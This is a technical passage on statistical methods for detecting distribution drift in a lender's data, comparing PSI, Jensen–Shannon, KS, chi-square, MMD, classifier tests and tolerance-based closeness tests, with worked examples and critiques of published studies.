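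Empty bins cause a further problem, because the PSI then requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Ba mentions two common workarounds, merging bins and setting the affected term to zero. Setting the term to zero can hide a serious fault. If a branch that supplied 5% of the rows disappears, its term becomes zero, and the other branches' shares rise only enough to add about 0.003 to the PSI.

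The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves this problem by comparing each share with the average of the two:

JS = ½ Σ [p × ln(2p / (p + q)) + q × ln(2q / (p + q))].

If a bin is empty in one sample, that sample's term is zero, but the other sample's term still reflects the difference. JS lies between 0 and ln 2, or 0.69. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) shows that the null distribution of JS is approximately that of the PSI scaled by one eighth. With ten bins, the 5% threshold is therefore 0.00042 for 10,000 rows a side and 0.021 for 200. Some software reports the square root of JS, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance. Its threshold at 10,000 rows is 0.021, so an analyst who confuses the two measures there will set a threshold that is wrong by a factor of about fifty.

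In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with 200 rows in each sample, the calibrated PSI raised false alarms 5.6% of the time and JS 4.3%. When they shifted a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation, the PSI detected the change 32% of the time and JS 27%. With 1,000 rows in each sample, both detected it about 96% of the time. They recommend at least 400 rows in each sample for the chi-square thresholds. For skewed data, they recommend bins with roughly equal counts rather than equal widths.

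JS and the PSI differ little in power compared with how much both lose by ignoring the order of the bins. A test on the difference in means would detect the same shift about 71% of the time with 200 rows in each sample, although it would miss a change that affected only the spread. JS is better than the PSI when bins may be empty, but neither is the best choice for a numerical variable if the lender has the original values.

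### Comparisons on real tables

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared several methods on the Adult Income table, a standard data set with 14 variables besides the outcome and about 30,000 rows after cleaning. Singh drew a batch from the unchanged data on each of 30 simulated days and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The PSI used ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2. Average numbers of days with a false alarm were:

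| Rows in each batch | PSI | KS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Singh also added a gradual shift to age, using batches of 200 rows. With a 5-year shift, PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the days after the shift began and KS on 30%. With a 20-year shift, PSI raised an alarm on 84% of those days and KS on 90%.

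The table confirms that a fixed PSI cut-off can fail badly on small batches, but its exact numbers may be unreliable. With 100 rows and a large reference, a PSI of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square value of 20 on nine degrees of freedom. An unchanged variable exceeds that value 1.8% of the time, so even 14 variables should cause false alarms on no more than about 8 days in 30, but the table reports 29. Sparse bins may explain the difference, since many columns in this table have rare values. The KS test also raised fewer false alarms than its stated 5% cut-off implies, since a single continuous variable should raise about 1.5 in 30 days. The KS results are identical with and without a correction for testing many variables, so both sets of results may have used the stricter cut-off. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that KS is inherently less prone to false alarms.

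Potgieter and colleagues, in the December 2025 revision of their paper, compared the measures on anonymised portfolios from a large South African financial institution. One portfolio had 10,000 borrowers in 20 risk categories, observed at six times. By Lewis's cut-offs, five of the observations showed little change and the sixth showed a moderate change. The PSI with thresholds from its null distribution gave a p-value below 1% for three observations, and KS did so for all six.

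Two features of this comparison favour KS. First, the KS test treated the reference shares as known, while the PSI thresholds allowed for noise in a reference sample of equal size. If the PSI had also treated the reference as known, it would have been significant at the 1% level in five cases. Second, the published counts rise across the risk categories in every observation. When the reference shares are equal, as they were here, this order gives the largest possible D for a given set of counts, but it does not affect the PSI. If the order came from the anonymisation rather than the bank's own risk grades, the KS results overstate the evidence of change.

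A poor choice of variables and rows can make the KS test useless. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) applied it to 11 variables from a table of about 137.5 million rows at the online retailer Trendyol. They divided the data into 50 consecutive blocks and added an artificial change to the later ones. The test raised an alarm on every block, including those without the change, a problem that a lower cut-off would not fix. They attribute this failure to identifier-like columns combined with taking the first rows of each block and of the reference instead of random ones.

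The lender can reasonably default to KS with a Wasserstein distance for income and debt, and a chi-square test for categories and missing values. The PSI is still useful in reports for people who already know it, as long as the lender also gives the threshold for the sample size. The thresholds below are for single tests at the 5% level with 10,000 rows in each sample.

| Kind of variable | Test | Threshold | What it misses |
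|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous number, such as income or debt | KS | 0.019 | Small changes in the tails; how far values moved |
| Continuous number with important tails | Anderson–Darling | By permutation | How far values moved |
| Number whose size of error matters | Wasserstein | By permutation | Many short moves; smaller changes when extreme values add noise |
| Number with many ties, such as age | KS | By permutation | Small changes in the tails; how far values moved |
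| Category, such as employment status, branch or repayment | Chi-square | 3.84 for two categories, 16.92 for ten | A change in one of many categories; the order of categories |
| Missing or present | Chi-square | 3.84 | Changes in the remaining values; a change in who leaves the field blank |
| Number or score in ten bins | PSI | 0.0034 | The order of bins; movement within a bin; vanished bins if their terms are set to zero |
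| Ten bins, some possibly empty | Jensen–Shannon | 0.00042 | The order of bins; movement within a bin |

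## Testing the relationships between variables

Suppose a faulty join shuffles the debts of 833 of the batch's 10,000 applicants among themselves. The batch still contains the same incomes and the same debts, so both marginal distributions are unchanged and no test on a single variable can detect the fault. But almost all of those applicants now have someone else's debt, and a model trained on the batch would underestimate how closely debt is related to income and to repayment.

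If the correlation of income and debt is 0.60 in the reference data, it is about zero among the shuffled rows, so over the whole batch it falls to 0.60 × (1 − 833/10,000) = 0.55. Fisher's z test can compare the two correlations. It converts each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

because z has nearly the same sampling noise whatever the value of r, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). The two values of z are 0.693 and 0.618. The standard error of their difference is √(2/9,997) = 0.0141, so the correlations differ by about 5.3 standard errors, which has a p-value of about one in eight million. The same test would detect a shuffle of only 430 debts about 80% of the time.

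Fisher's formula assumes that the variables are roughly normal. Incomes and debts are usually skewed, so the lender should take logarithms first or replace the formula with a permutation test that moves whole rows.

### Tests for particular relationships

Fisher's test works well here because the fault weakens a straight-line relationship between two numerical variables. Correlation can be close to zero for a curved relationship, so if debt peaked in middle age, the test could miss a fault that shuffled the ages.

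For categories, the lender can apply the chi-square test to combinations of values. In the earlier table of employment and repayment, where both marginals matched, the four combinations give X² = 110, against a 5% threshold of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom. This test detects any kind of dependence between the two variables, but a table for two variables can't show a pattern that needs three. Suppose half the applicants in each employment group apply at city branches, and default rates change as follows:

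| Group | Applicants | Default rate, reference | Default rate, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, city | 4,000 | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Employed, rural | 4,000 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Not employed, city | 1,000 | 20% | 24% |
| Not employed, rural | 1,000 | 20% | 16% |

The default rate is still 7.5% for employed applicants, 20% for the others, and 10% at both city and rural branches. All three two-way tables are therefore identical in the reference and the batch. A chi-square test on all eight combinations of employment, location and repayment gives 15.9, just above the threshold of 14.07. But larger tables soon have more cells than applicants. With ten bins each for income, debt and age, two employment statuses, 50 branches and two repayment outcomes, a table for all six variables would have 200,000 cells for 10,000 applicants.

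Several numerical variables can share one test if the lender compares their covariance matrices, which hold every variable's variance and every pair's covariance. Box's M test does this with determinants. For two sets of n rows, with covariance matrices S₁ and S₂ and average S, it is approximately

M = n × (2 ln|S| − ln|S₁| − ln|S₂|).

For standardised income and debt in the shuffled batch, M = 10,000 × (2 ln 0.66938 − ln 0.64 − ln 0.6975), or about 37, which is above the threshold of 7.81. Box's test is very sensitive to departures from normality, so a permutation test is again safer. Box's test also reacts to changes in a single variable's variance, and it misses the same curved and three-way relationships that correlations miss.

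The lender can compare copulas to separate dependence from the marginals. A copula is the joint distribution that remains after replacing each value with its rank, expressed as a share of the rows. For every pair of cut-offs u and v, the lender computes the share of applicants whose income rank is at most u and whose debt rank is at most v, then adds up the squared differences between the two sets. If income and debt are normal, the share of applicants below the median on both falls from 35.2% to 34.4% in the shuffled batch. Unlike correlation, this comparison can detect curved relationships. It ignores changes in the marginals, and it is less suitable for categories and variables with many ties, which have no unique ranking. If the marginals may also differ, the lender should rank each set separately before shuffling and rank the rows again in every mock set, which gives an approximate p-value.

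### Maximum mean discrepancy

General tests compare whole rows, so the lender doesn't have to name a relationship in advance. For example, suppose half the reference applicants have low income and low debt, written (0, 0), and half have high income and high debt, (1, 1). In the batch, half are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). Each variable is still half zeros and half ones, but the batch shares no combinations with the reference data.

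Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference between the two sets' averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. For the smooth functions they use, its square depends only on similarities between pairs of rows:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

Here X and X′ are independent random rows from the reference distribution, Y and Y′ are independent random rows from the batch distribution, and E is the average. The kernel k measures the similarity of two rows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

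k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the rows and h is the bandwidth. Identical rows have a similarity of 1, and distant rows have a similarity near 0.

With h = 1, the two kinds of reference row are √2 apart and have a similarity of 0.368. Two random reference rows are identical half the time, so their average similarity is (1 + 0.368) / 2 = 0.684. The same is true in the batch. Every reference row is at a distance of 1 from every batch row, which gives a similarity of 0.6065. Therefore

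MMD² = 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.155.

If the batch had the same distribution as the reference, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero.

With real data, the lender averages over all pairs of rows, leaving out each row's similarity to itself. This gives an unbiased estimate, which can be slightly negative when nothing has changed. The lender then uses the permutation test to set the threshold. Before computing distances, the lender should divide each numerical variable by its standard deviation in the reference data and turn each category into a column of zeros and ones. Otherwise a debt measured in euros would affect the distances far more than an age measured in years.

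The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues show that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", meaning that the MMD between the true distributions is zero only when they are identical. A sample may still be too small to reveal a difference.

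The bandwidth also affects power. A very large bandwidth makes all rows look alike, and a very small one makes each row resemble only itself. A common choice is the median distance between pairs of rows, but it is not guaranteed to be the best. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, describe two alternatives. An analyst can choose the kernel on half the data and test on the other half, which often loses power, or combine several kernels chosen in advance.

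Because the MMD test is general, it has little power to detect the shuffled debts. If income and debt are normal and the bandwidth is 1.5 standard deviations, which is close to the median distance, the MMD² between the reference and a fully shuffled batch is 0.0117. Shuffling a share s of the rows multiplies this by s², so the fault in the example gives 0.0833² × 0.0117 = 0.00008. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.00006 when nothing has changed. The test would therefore detect the fault only about a quarter of the time, and would need roughly 1,300 shuffled rows to reach 80% power. Fisher's test needs a third as many because it looks for only one kind of change.

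MMD can also perform poorly on small batches and changes in spread. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used it to detect images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The detection rate fell from 91% with 100 images per batch to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. The altered images were clearly more spread out than clean ones in the classifier's internal representation, but the MMD values of clean and altered batches largely overlapped.

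### Random Fourier features and energy distance

An exact MMD test compares every row with every other row. For the lender's 20,000 rows, the table of similarities has 400 million entries, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For a million rows, the table would have a trillion entries.

Random Fourier features avoid this table by giving each row a short list of numbers whose products approximate the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, the method works as follows:

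1. Draw R random vectors ω, with each component normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1/h.
2. For every row x and every ω, compute cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where ω·x is the sum of the products of their components.
3. Average each of these 2R numbers over the reference and over the batch.
4. Add up the squared differences between the two sets of averages and divide by R.

With R = 200, the lender stores 8 million numbers instead of 400 million. It also computes them only once, because each shuffle in the permutation test only needs new averages.

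Choi and Kim prove that for any fixed R, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which the approximate test detects a difference hardly more often than its false alarm rate, however many rows it uses. This happens because two distributions can agree at all the frequencies drawn and differ elsewhere. If R grows with the number of rows, however slowly, the test eventually detects any fixed difference. For sufficiently smooth distributions, it can match the best achievable rate of detection in less time than the exact test. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a more elaborate version of MMD, if the number of features is large enough.

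Energy distance replaces similarities with ordinary distances:

energy distance = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

In the small example, rows from different sets are always 1 apart, and two random rows from the same set are 0.707 apart on average, so the energy distance is 2 × 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 = 0.586. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives a general form of this formula and notes that the distance is zero only when the distributions are the same. The energy distance is a kind of MMD with a distance-based kernel. It is convenient because it has no bandwidth to choose, but this also means the lender can't adjust it to detect fine local changes. The variables still need comparable scales, and the exact calculation compares every pair of rows.

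### Training a classifier to tell old rows from new

If a classifier can predict whether an unseen row comes from the reference or the batch, the two distributions must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a test:

1. Mark each reference row 0 and each batch row 1.
2. Pool the rows, shuffle them and set some aside, for example half.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the mark.
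4. Measure its accuracy on the rows set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

If nothing has changed, the accuracy on n held-out rows is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For 10,000 rows its standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so the one-sided 5% threshold is 50.8%. The lender should keep each household entirely in one half of the split. Otherwise the classifier could use a partner in the training half to classify a held-out applicant, and accuracy would rise even if the distribution had not changed.

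Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε,

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example of the shuffled debts, even a perfect classifier that used only income and debt would be right just 51.0% of the time, because most rows are unaffected and many shuffled rows look plausible. With ε = 0.0099 and n = 10,000, its power would be about 63%. A classifier that had to learn the pattern from the data would do worse.

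The choice of classifier also matters. In the example with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one set and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other, a small decision tree separates the sets perfectly. Logistic regression on the same two columns does no better than guessing, because the means are equal and its best fit gives both variables a weight of zero. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reports that the drift detector D3 uses logistic regression by default. The lender could instead use an ensemble of decision trees, or add products of variables as inputs to the logistic regression. More flexible models can detect more patterns but need more training rows, which leaves fewer for the test.

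*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) identifies this loss of rows as one weakness of classifier tests. Another is that accuracy counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, which reduces power. The lender can reduce this second problem with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random batch row receives a higher score than a random reference row. It can get a p-value by shuffling the marks on the held-out rows, without retraining the classifier. Cross-validation uses every row by holding out each part of the data in turn. But the classifiers trained for different parts share training data, so the simple formula no longer applies and they have to be retrained for every shuffle.

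The test needs a further adjustment when the two sets differ in size. With 100,000 reference rows and 10,000 batch rows, a classifier that always chose the reference would be right 91% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) therefore suggests changing the score at which the classifier assigns a row to the batch. The lender can also draw the same number of rows from each set.

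In five comparisons by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, each with 138 to 394 test documents, a small neural network always detected the difference between conference papers from different fields. The exact MMD test detected it 88% to 100% of the time, and a faster version that compares only some pairs of documents detected it 24% to 97% of the time. Large differences in high-dimensional text like these favour a classifier more than a subtle fault in two columns does. Classifier scores can also help locate a change by showing which rows look new.

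### Random projections and sliced Wasserstein distance

Another approach turns a change in dependence into a change in a single variable. A projection multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results, giving one number per row. In the small example, adding income and debt gives 0 or 2 for reference rows and always 1 for batch rows, so a test that compares the distributions of the sum detects the change, while a projection onto income alone does not reveal it.

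The lender can draw the weights at random, apply the KS test to each projection, and divide the cut-off by the number of projections. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below the intended level. But Hinder and colleagues conclude that random projections do not perform well in practice.

The shuffled debts illustrate one reason. The best projection is standardised debt minus standardised income, whose variance rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In a test on the variance, that change would be about 5.9 standard errors. But the KS distance is only 0.009 before noise, less than half the single-test threshold of 0.019, so the KS test would usually miss the fault even with the right projection. If the lender knows that a combination of variables matters, such as the ratio of debt to income, it should add that combination as a variable and test its spread as well as its distribution.

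The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the Wasserstein distances along many random directions. Each distance requires only a projection and a sort, so the calculation is practical for large data sets. Like the Wasserstein distance, the average has no general threshold. The average can also dilute a change that affects only a few of many possible directions.

The table below compares the general tests by the computation they require and their calibration. N is the total number of rows and d is the number of columns after preparation.

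| Test | Approximate work | Threshold | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MMD | N² × d | Permutation | Small changes on a scale that does not suit the bandwidth |
| MMD with R random features | N × R × d | Permutation, reusing the features | The same, and differences outside the chosen frequencies |
| Energy distance | N² × d | Permutation | Small local changes |
| Classifier | One training run, plus a score for each held-out row | Normal formula for accuracy; shuffled marks for other scores | Patterns the model cannot learn from the training rows |
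| KS on K projections | K × N × (d + log N) | KS formula with a correction for K tests | Changes in directions not drawn |
| Sliced Wasserstein with P directions | P × N × (d + log N) | Permutation | Changes confined to a few directions |

### Early evidence from images

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), the best-known comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton simulated shifts in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise, moved or rotated images, removed part of one class, or made adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They tested between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered collections against clean ones, using a cut-off of 0.05 and five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of all simulated shifts that each method detected.

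| Test and representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on each output of an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD on the output of an untrained neural network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. They did not run MMD on 10,000 images because it required too much computation. Shifts that affected only 10% of the images were the hardest to detect. With 1,000 images, the best separate tests detected 54% of these shifts and the best MMD test detected 44%.

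Despite these results, the lender may still need joint tests. Noise and rotation change the distributions of individual pixels, so separate tests can detect them. The KS tests that did best were also run on the outputs of a classifier, each of which depends on many pixels together. None of the simulated shifts changed the dependence between variables while keeping every marginal fixed, as the shuffled join does.

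### A study of labelled streams and a production table

Pullu and colleagues examined such changes more directly. They first repeated part of *Failing Loudly* to check their software. Their detection rates for KS on pixels, KS on random projections and exact MMD differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, although two results for KS on random projections were off by about 14 points. They also tested random-feature MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance on 60 pairs of unchanged image samples at each sample size. Random-feature MMD, with a permutation threshold, had a false alarm rate consistent with the intended 5%. Sliced Wasserstein, with a fixed threshold of 0.05, gave false alarms 50% to 100% of the time.

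They then used 20 artificial data streams from five families. The designers of these streams kept the marginal distributions of the features (the variables other than the label) fixed while changing how the label depended on them. Each method detected either all the streams in a family or none:

| Tests | Variables tested | Families detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single-variable tests, including chi-square and PSI | Features | 1 of 5 |
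| KS on each variable with a Bonferroni correction | Features and label | 3 of 5 |
| MMD, random-feature MMD, projected KS and sliced Wasserstein | Features and label | 5 of 5 |

The single-variable tests had 0% recall in four of the five families, while the multivariate tests had 100% recall in all five. The single-variable tests succeeded in the fifth family only because a flaw in the stream generator rescaled the label column whenever the rule changed.

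The main caveat, which Pullu and colleagues state, is that the multivariate tests included the label, so they could have detected a change in how often each label occurred, a change in dependence, or both. The per-variable KS test helps to separate these explanations. Since the features' marginals were fixed, the KS test probably detected a change in the label's marginal in the three families where it succeeded. The two families it missed, SINE and MIXED, are therefore better evidence that the multivariate tests detected a change in dependence. However, the Bonferroni correction may also have hidden a small change in the label in those two families.

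Recall alone is also not enough, since a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. This is a particular concern for sliced Wasserstein, which raised false alarms on unchanged images. When Pullu and colleagues moved a window of 5,000 rows along the streams, exact MMD gave low p-values around every change in the MIXED family and high p-values elsewhere, while per-variable KS found none of the changes. This is the study's clearest evidence for a joint test. It agrees with controlled experiments by Hinder and colleagues, cited in the study, in which per-variable KS did little better than chance when only correlations changed.

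The final experiment used the Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows described earlier. The table had no usable outcome column, so Pullu and colleagues created a label from existing variables. The label was initially positive if a product collection had any visual similarity to the item it was built around, which was true of 22% of rows. In the last 40% of the table, they kept the features the same but switched some rows to a rule based on textual similarity, under which 45% would be positive. They compared each of the table's 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows with the same 100,000 reference rows, using ten features and the label.

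They tested a strong and a weak version of the change, each with four patterns over time. The strong version flipped 5.2% to 10.3% of all labels, and the weak version 0.29% to 0.57%. These figures are averages over the whole table, most of which the change did not affect. The study's formulas imply that in a fully affected block, the strong version flipped about 26% of labels and the weak version about 1.4%.

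Pullu and colleagues set the threshold for random-feature MMD using the 29 unchanged blocks from one scenario. They rounded the 99th percentile of the 29 values, 0.00293, up to 0.003 and used that threshold in all eight scenarios. The table shows the share of affected blocks that each of the two most successful methods detected.

| Pattern of change | Random-feature MMD, strong | Random-feature MMD, weak | Sliced Wasserstein, strong | Sliced Wasserstein, weak |
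|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 95% | 0% | 95% | 10% |
| Gradual | 71% | 0% | 76% | 14% |
| Incremental | 71% | 0% | 76% | 14% |
| Recurring | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

On average across the four strong scenarios, random-feature MMD detected 80.4% of affected blocks and raised alarms on 3.2% of unaffected ones. Its value had a correlation of 0.94 with the size of the change. Sliced Wasserstein detected 82.7% of affected blocks but raised alarms on about 10% of unaffected ones. It detected few affected blocks in the weak scenarios, hardly more than its false alarm rate would produce.

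The false alarm rate for random-feature MMD is uncertain. One false alarm in 29 blocks gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 17.2%, and 29 values that share one reference sample cannot establish a 1% rate. In one scenario, the same blocks both set the threshold and contributed to the reported rate. A single unusual block largely determined the threshold. Its MMD value was about 20 times the average for unchanged blocks because its data really were different, with collections 19% larger on average and lower similarity scores. This raised the threshold to about 15 times that average, so the test may have missed some weak changes. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once and used only one company's table, so they describe the weak result as a failure of this particular setup rather than a general limit of the method.

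The label again complicates the interpretation because the strong change raised the share of positive labels by up to ten percentage points. A chi-square test on the label alone would easily detect this in samples of this size. The experiment therefore shows that random-feature MMD can track a large change in a very large table, but not that it detected a change in dependence. Pullu and colleagues propose separating changes in the label from changes in dependence by running the tests on the features alone, the label alone, both together, and both with the labels shuffled.

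Like the per-variable KS test, exact MMD and projected KS raised alarms on nearly every block, changed or not. In the per-variable test, the identifier columns produced a distance of about 0.20 in every block, compared with about 0.06 for the altered label. Pullu and colleagues did not repeat the test without the identifiers or with matched samples, so it is unclear whether the identifiers themselves or the unequal sampling caused the large distance. Exact MMD raised alarms on 98% of unaffected blocks, which they suspect was partly due to small differences in bandwidth between blocks. A simpler possible explanation is that its samples really differed, because the test used the same identifier columns and took rows by position. Random-feature MMD used the same columns, but its threshold came from unchanged blocks and so allowed for differences that were always present. Its advantage over exact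 MMD therefore probably came from its calibration and larger samples, not from the approximation.

The approximation did make those larger samples practical to test. On a computing cluster, random-feature MMD took a median of 2.7 seconds to test a full block of 2.75 million rows, while exact MMD took 36 seconds on a subsample of only 3,000 rows from each side.

The lender could sensibly combine Fisher's test on the few numerical relationships that matter most to the model, chi-square tests on repayment combined with employment and branch location, and a random-feature MMD test on all the variables to look for changes the lender did not anticipate. It should run the MMD test both with and without the repayment label. A permutation threshold shows whether two sets differ more than chance would explain, and a threshold from earlier accepted batches shows whether they differ more than usual.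 With one batch a week, collecting even 29 values for the second threshold would take more than six months, so the lender would have to start with permutation.

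## Deciding when a shift is large enough to act on

A small p-value is evidence that a shift is real, but it does not measure how large the shift is or whether it harms the model. The lender has to assess both separately, because a tiny shift can produce a very small p-value, and a large one can leave the model's accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

### Why a small p-value is not enough

The more rows a test uses, the smaller the shifts it can detect. With 10,000 rows on each side, the 5% threshold for the KS distance D is 0.019. With a million rows on each side it is

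1.358 × √(2/1,000,000) = 0.0019.

Suppose every applicant's income rises by 200 a year, or half a percent of the mean. If incomes are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20,000, the KS statistic D is about 0.004. The KS test would rarely detect this rise with 10,000 rows and would almost always detect it with a million, although the rise would change almost no lending decisions. Testing a random 10,000 of the million rows would usually prevent the alarm, but then an arbitrary sample size would determine which shifts trigger one.

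Zinkevich and colleagues preferred to set a limit on the distance between distributions, because statistical tests on very large data sets flag tiny differences. They measured distance as the largest change in any category's share, so that engineers could interpret it when choosing the limit. With a limit of 0.01, no category's share may rise or fall by more than one percentage point.

However, a distance limit alone does not account for sampling noise. If 20% of applicants are not employed, a branch with 200 rows would exceed a limit of 0.01 roughly 70% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. The usual PSI cut-offs have the same weakness.

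### Adding a tolerance to the test

The lender can combine both approaches by choosing a tolerance, the size of shift it accepts as harmless, and adding a margin for sampling noise. Suppose it accepts a true D of up to 0.05 for income. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the cumulative distribution of a sample strays from the true one. For n independent rows, the probability that the largest gap exceeds e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). Setting this to 0.025 for each of the two samples gives

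e = √(ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) = 0.0148.

With at least 95% probability, the two sampling errors together change D by no more than 2 × 0.0148, or 0.030. The lender therefore raises an alarm when the observed D exceeds 0.05 + 0.030 = 0.080. With a million rows on each side, the margin shrinks to 0.003 and the threshold to 0.053. As the amount of data grows, the threshold approaches the tolerance of 0.05 rather than zero.

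The margin is cautious because it allows for the largest errors in both samples to occur at the same income and in opposite directions. As a result, the true D must be about 0.086 for the rule to raise an alarm 80% of the time.

A shift can exceed the tolerance without raising an alarm. If the observed D is 0.07, the true value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.10. To show that the shift is acceptable, the lender has to subtract the margin from the tolerance instead of adding it, and require an observed D of at most 0.05 − 0.030 = 0.020. An unchanged batch of 10,000 rows meets this requirement about 96% of the time. A branch with 200 rows can never meet it, because its margin against the full reference is 0.12, which is larger than the tolerance.

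A tolerance is suitable for drift, but the lender should correct any error it can identify, whatever its size. If a branch that supplies 5% of the rows reports monthly instead of yearly incomes, D is at most 0.05, ignoring sampling noise, so this rule would accept 500 wrong incomes.

### A tolerance for the joint distribution

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to whole rows in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* The null hypothesis of their closeness test is that the distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance, ε. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary two-sample test.

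The permutation test cannot supply the threshold for a positive ε. Shuffling draws both mock sets from the same pool, so the mock distances show only how much two sets differ by chance when there is no true shift. For income, the shuffled threshold would stay near 0.019 even if the lender accepted shifts of up to 0.05, so a harmless true shift of 0.04 would almost always cause an alarm.

Zhou and colleagues instead derive the threshold from the distribution of the estimated distance when the true distance is exactly ε. For large samples of m rows each, this distribution is approximately normal, and the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is

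ε + 1.645 × σ / √m,

where σ measures the variability of the estimate and comes from the same data. Like the rule for D, this is a tolerance plus a margin that shrinks as the number of rows grows.

Their distance is a rescaled version of MMD. They found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easily a test separates them. In one experiment, they held MMD² at 0.005 and compared samples of 50 rows. The p-values were smaller when the distributions were more concentrated, meaning that rows from the same set were more alike. The norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD) therefore divides by a quantity that is smaller for concentrated distributions:

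NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − E[k(X, X′)] − E[k(Y, Y′)]).

K is the highest possible similarity, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel, and the other terms are the average similarities within each set. In the earlier example with two kinds of row in each set, MMD² was 0.155 and both averages were 0.684, so NAMMD = 0.155 / (4 − 1.368) = 0.059. For the kernels that Zhou and colleagues consider, NAMMD is always between 0 and 1.

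To choose ε, they suggest measuring the distance between two data sets whose difference has proved acceptable. The lender could use two past periods between which its model kept working well. Without such a pair, it could add noise to the reference data and set ε to the distance between the original and noisy versions at the largest amount of noise it considers negligible. The formula treats ε as exact, so the lender should estimate it from a large sample. If ε came from samples no larger than the ones in the test, with similar variability, the false alarm rate when the true distance equals the tolerance would be about 12% instead of 5%.

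With the same kernel for both distances, NAMMD averaged 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points more power than MMD across five benchmark data sets. At a tolerance of 0.3, for example, NAMMD detected 95.5% of excessive shifts and MMD detected 92.8%. NAMMD also had more power than an existing closeness test for categorical data at small tolerances (93.4% against 80.0%), but the advantage almost vanished at large ones. In separate checks on photographs, where the distance was exactly at the tolerance, NAMMD raised false alarms 2.7% to 5.2% of the time.

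In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues related the distance to a model's behaviour. They sorted 1,000 image classes by how much a classifier's confidence differed between two collections of photographs, then divided the classes into ten groups. They set the tolerance to the distance for one group. Groups with smaller differences in confidence triggered alarms about 5% of the time, and groups with larger differences did so more often. This is encouraging, but the test used features from the same kind of network whose confidence it was meant to track, and a difference in confidence need not mean a difference in accuracy.

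NAMMD, which rescales MMD, is proven to have more power than MMD only when the new pair of distributions is more concentrated than the pair used to set the tolerance. Rescaling makes the distance a better guide to how easily a test can separate two sets, but the distance still doesn't measure how much the difference matters to a model.

The bandwidth had a larger effect than the choice between the two distances. In a simulation with 150 rows per sample, NAMMD had 52% power at the commonly used median bandwidth, 92% at 0.3 times the median and 8% at twice the median. The lender must also use the same kernel for every comparison, or the distances and ε will not be on the same scale. The formula assumes independent rows, so applications from the same household would require a different threshold, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.

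They suggest reading the absence of an alarm as "within tolerance". That is too generous, for the same reason as with D.

### Thresholds from past batches

If the lender has no basis for choosing a tolerance, it can check whether a new batch differs from the reference more than past accepted batches did. Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022), in *popmon*, describe an open-source package from ING Bank that learns its limits in a similar way. It takes a summary of the data, such as a mean or a quantile, and calculates

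z = (new value − average of past values) / standard deviation of past values.

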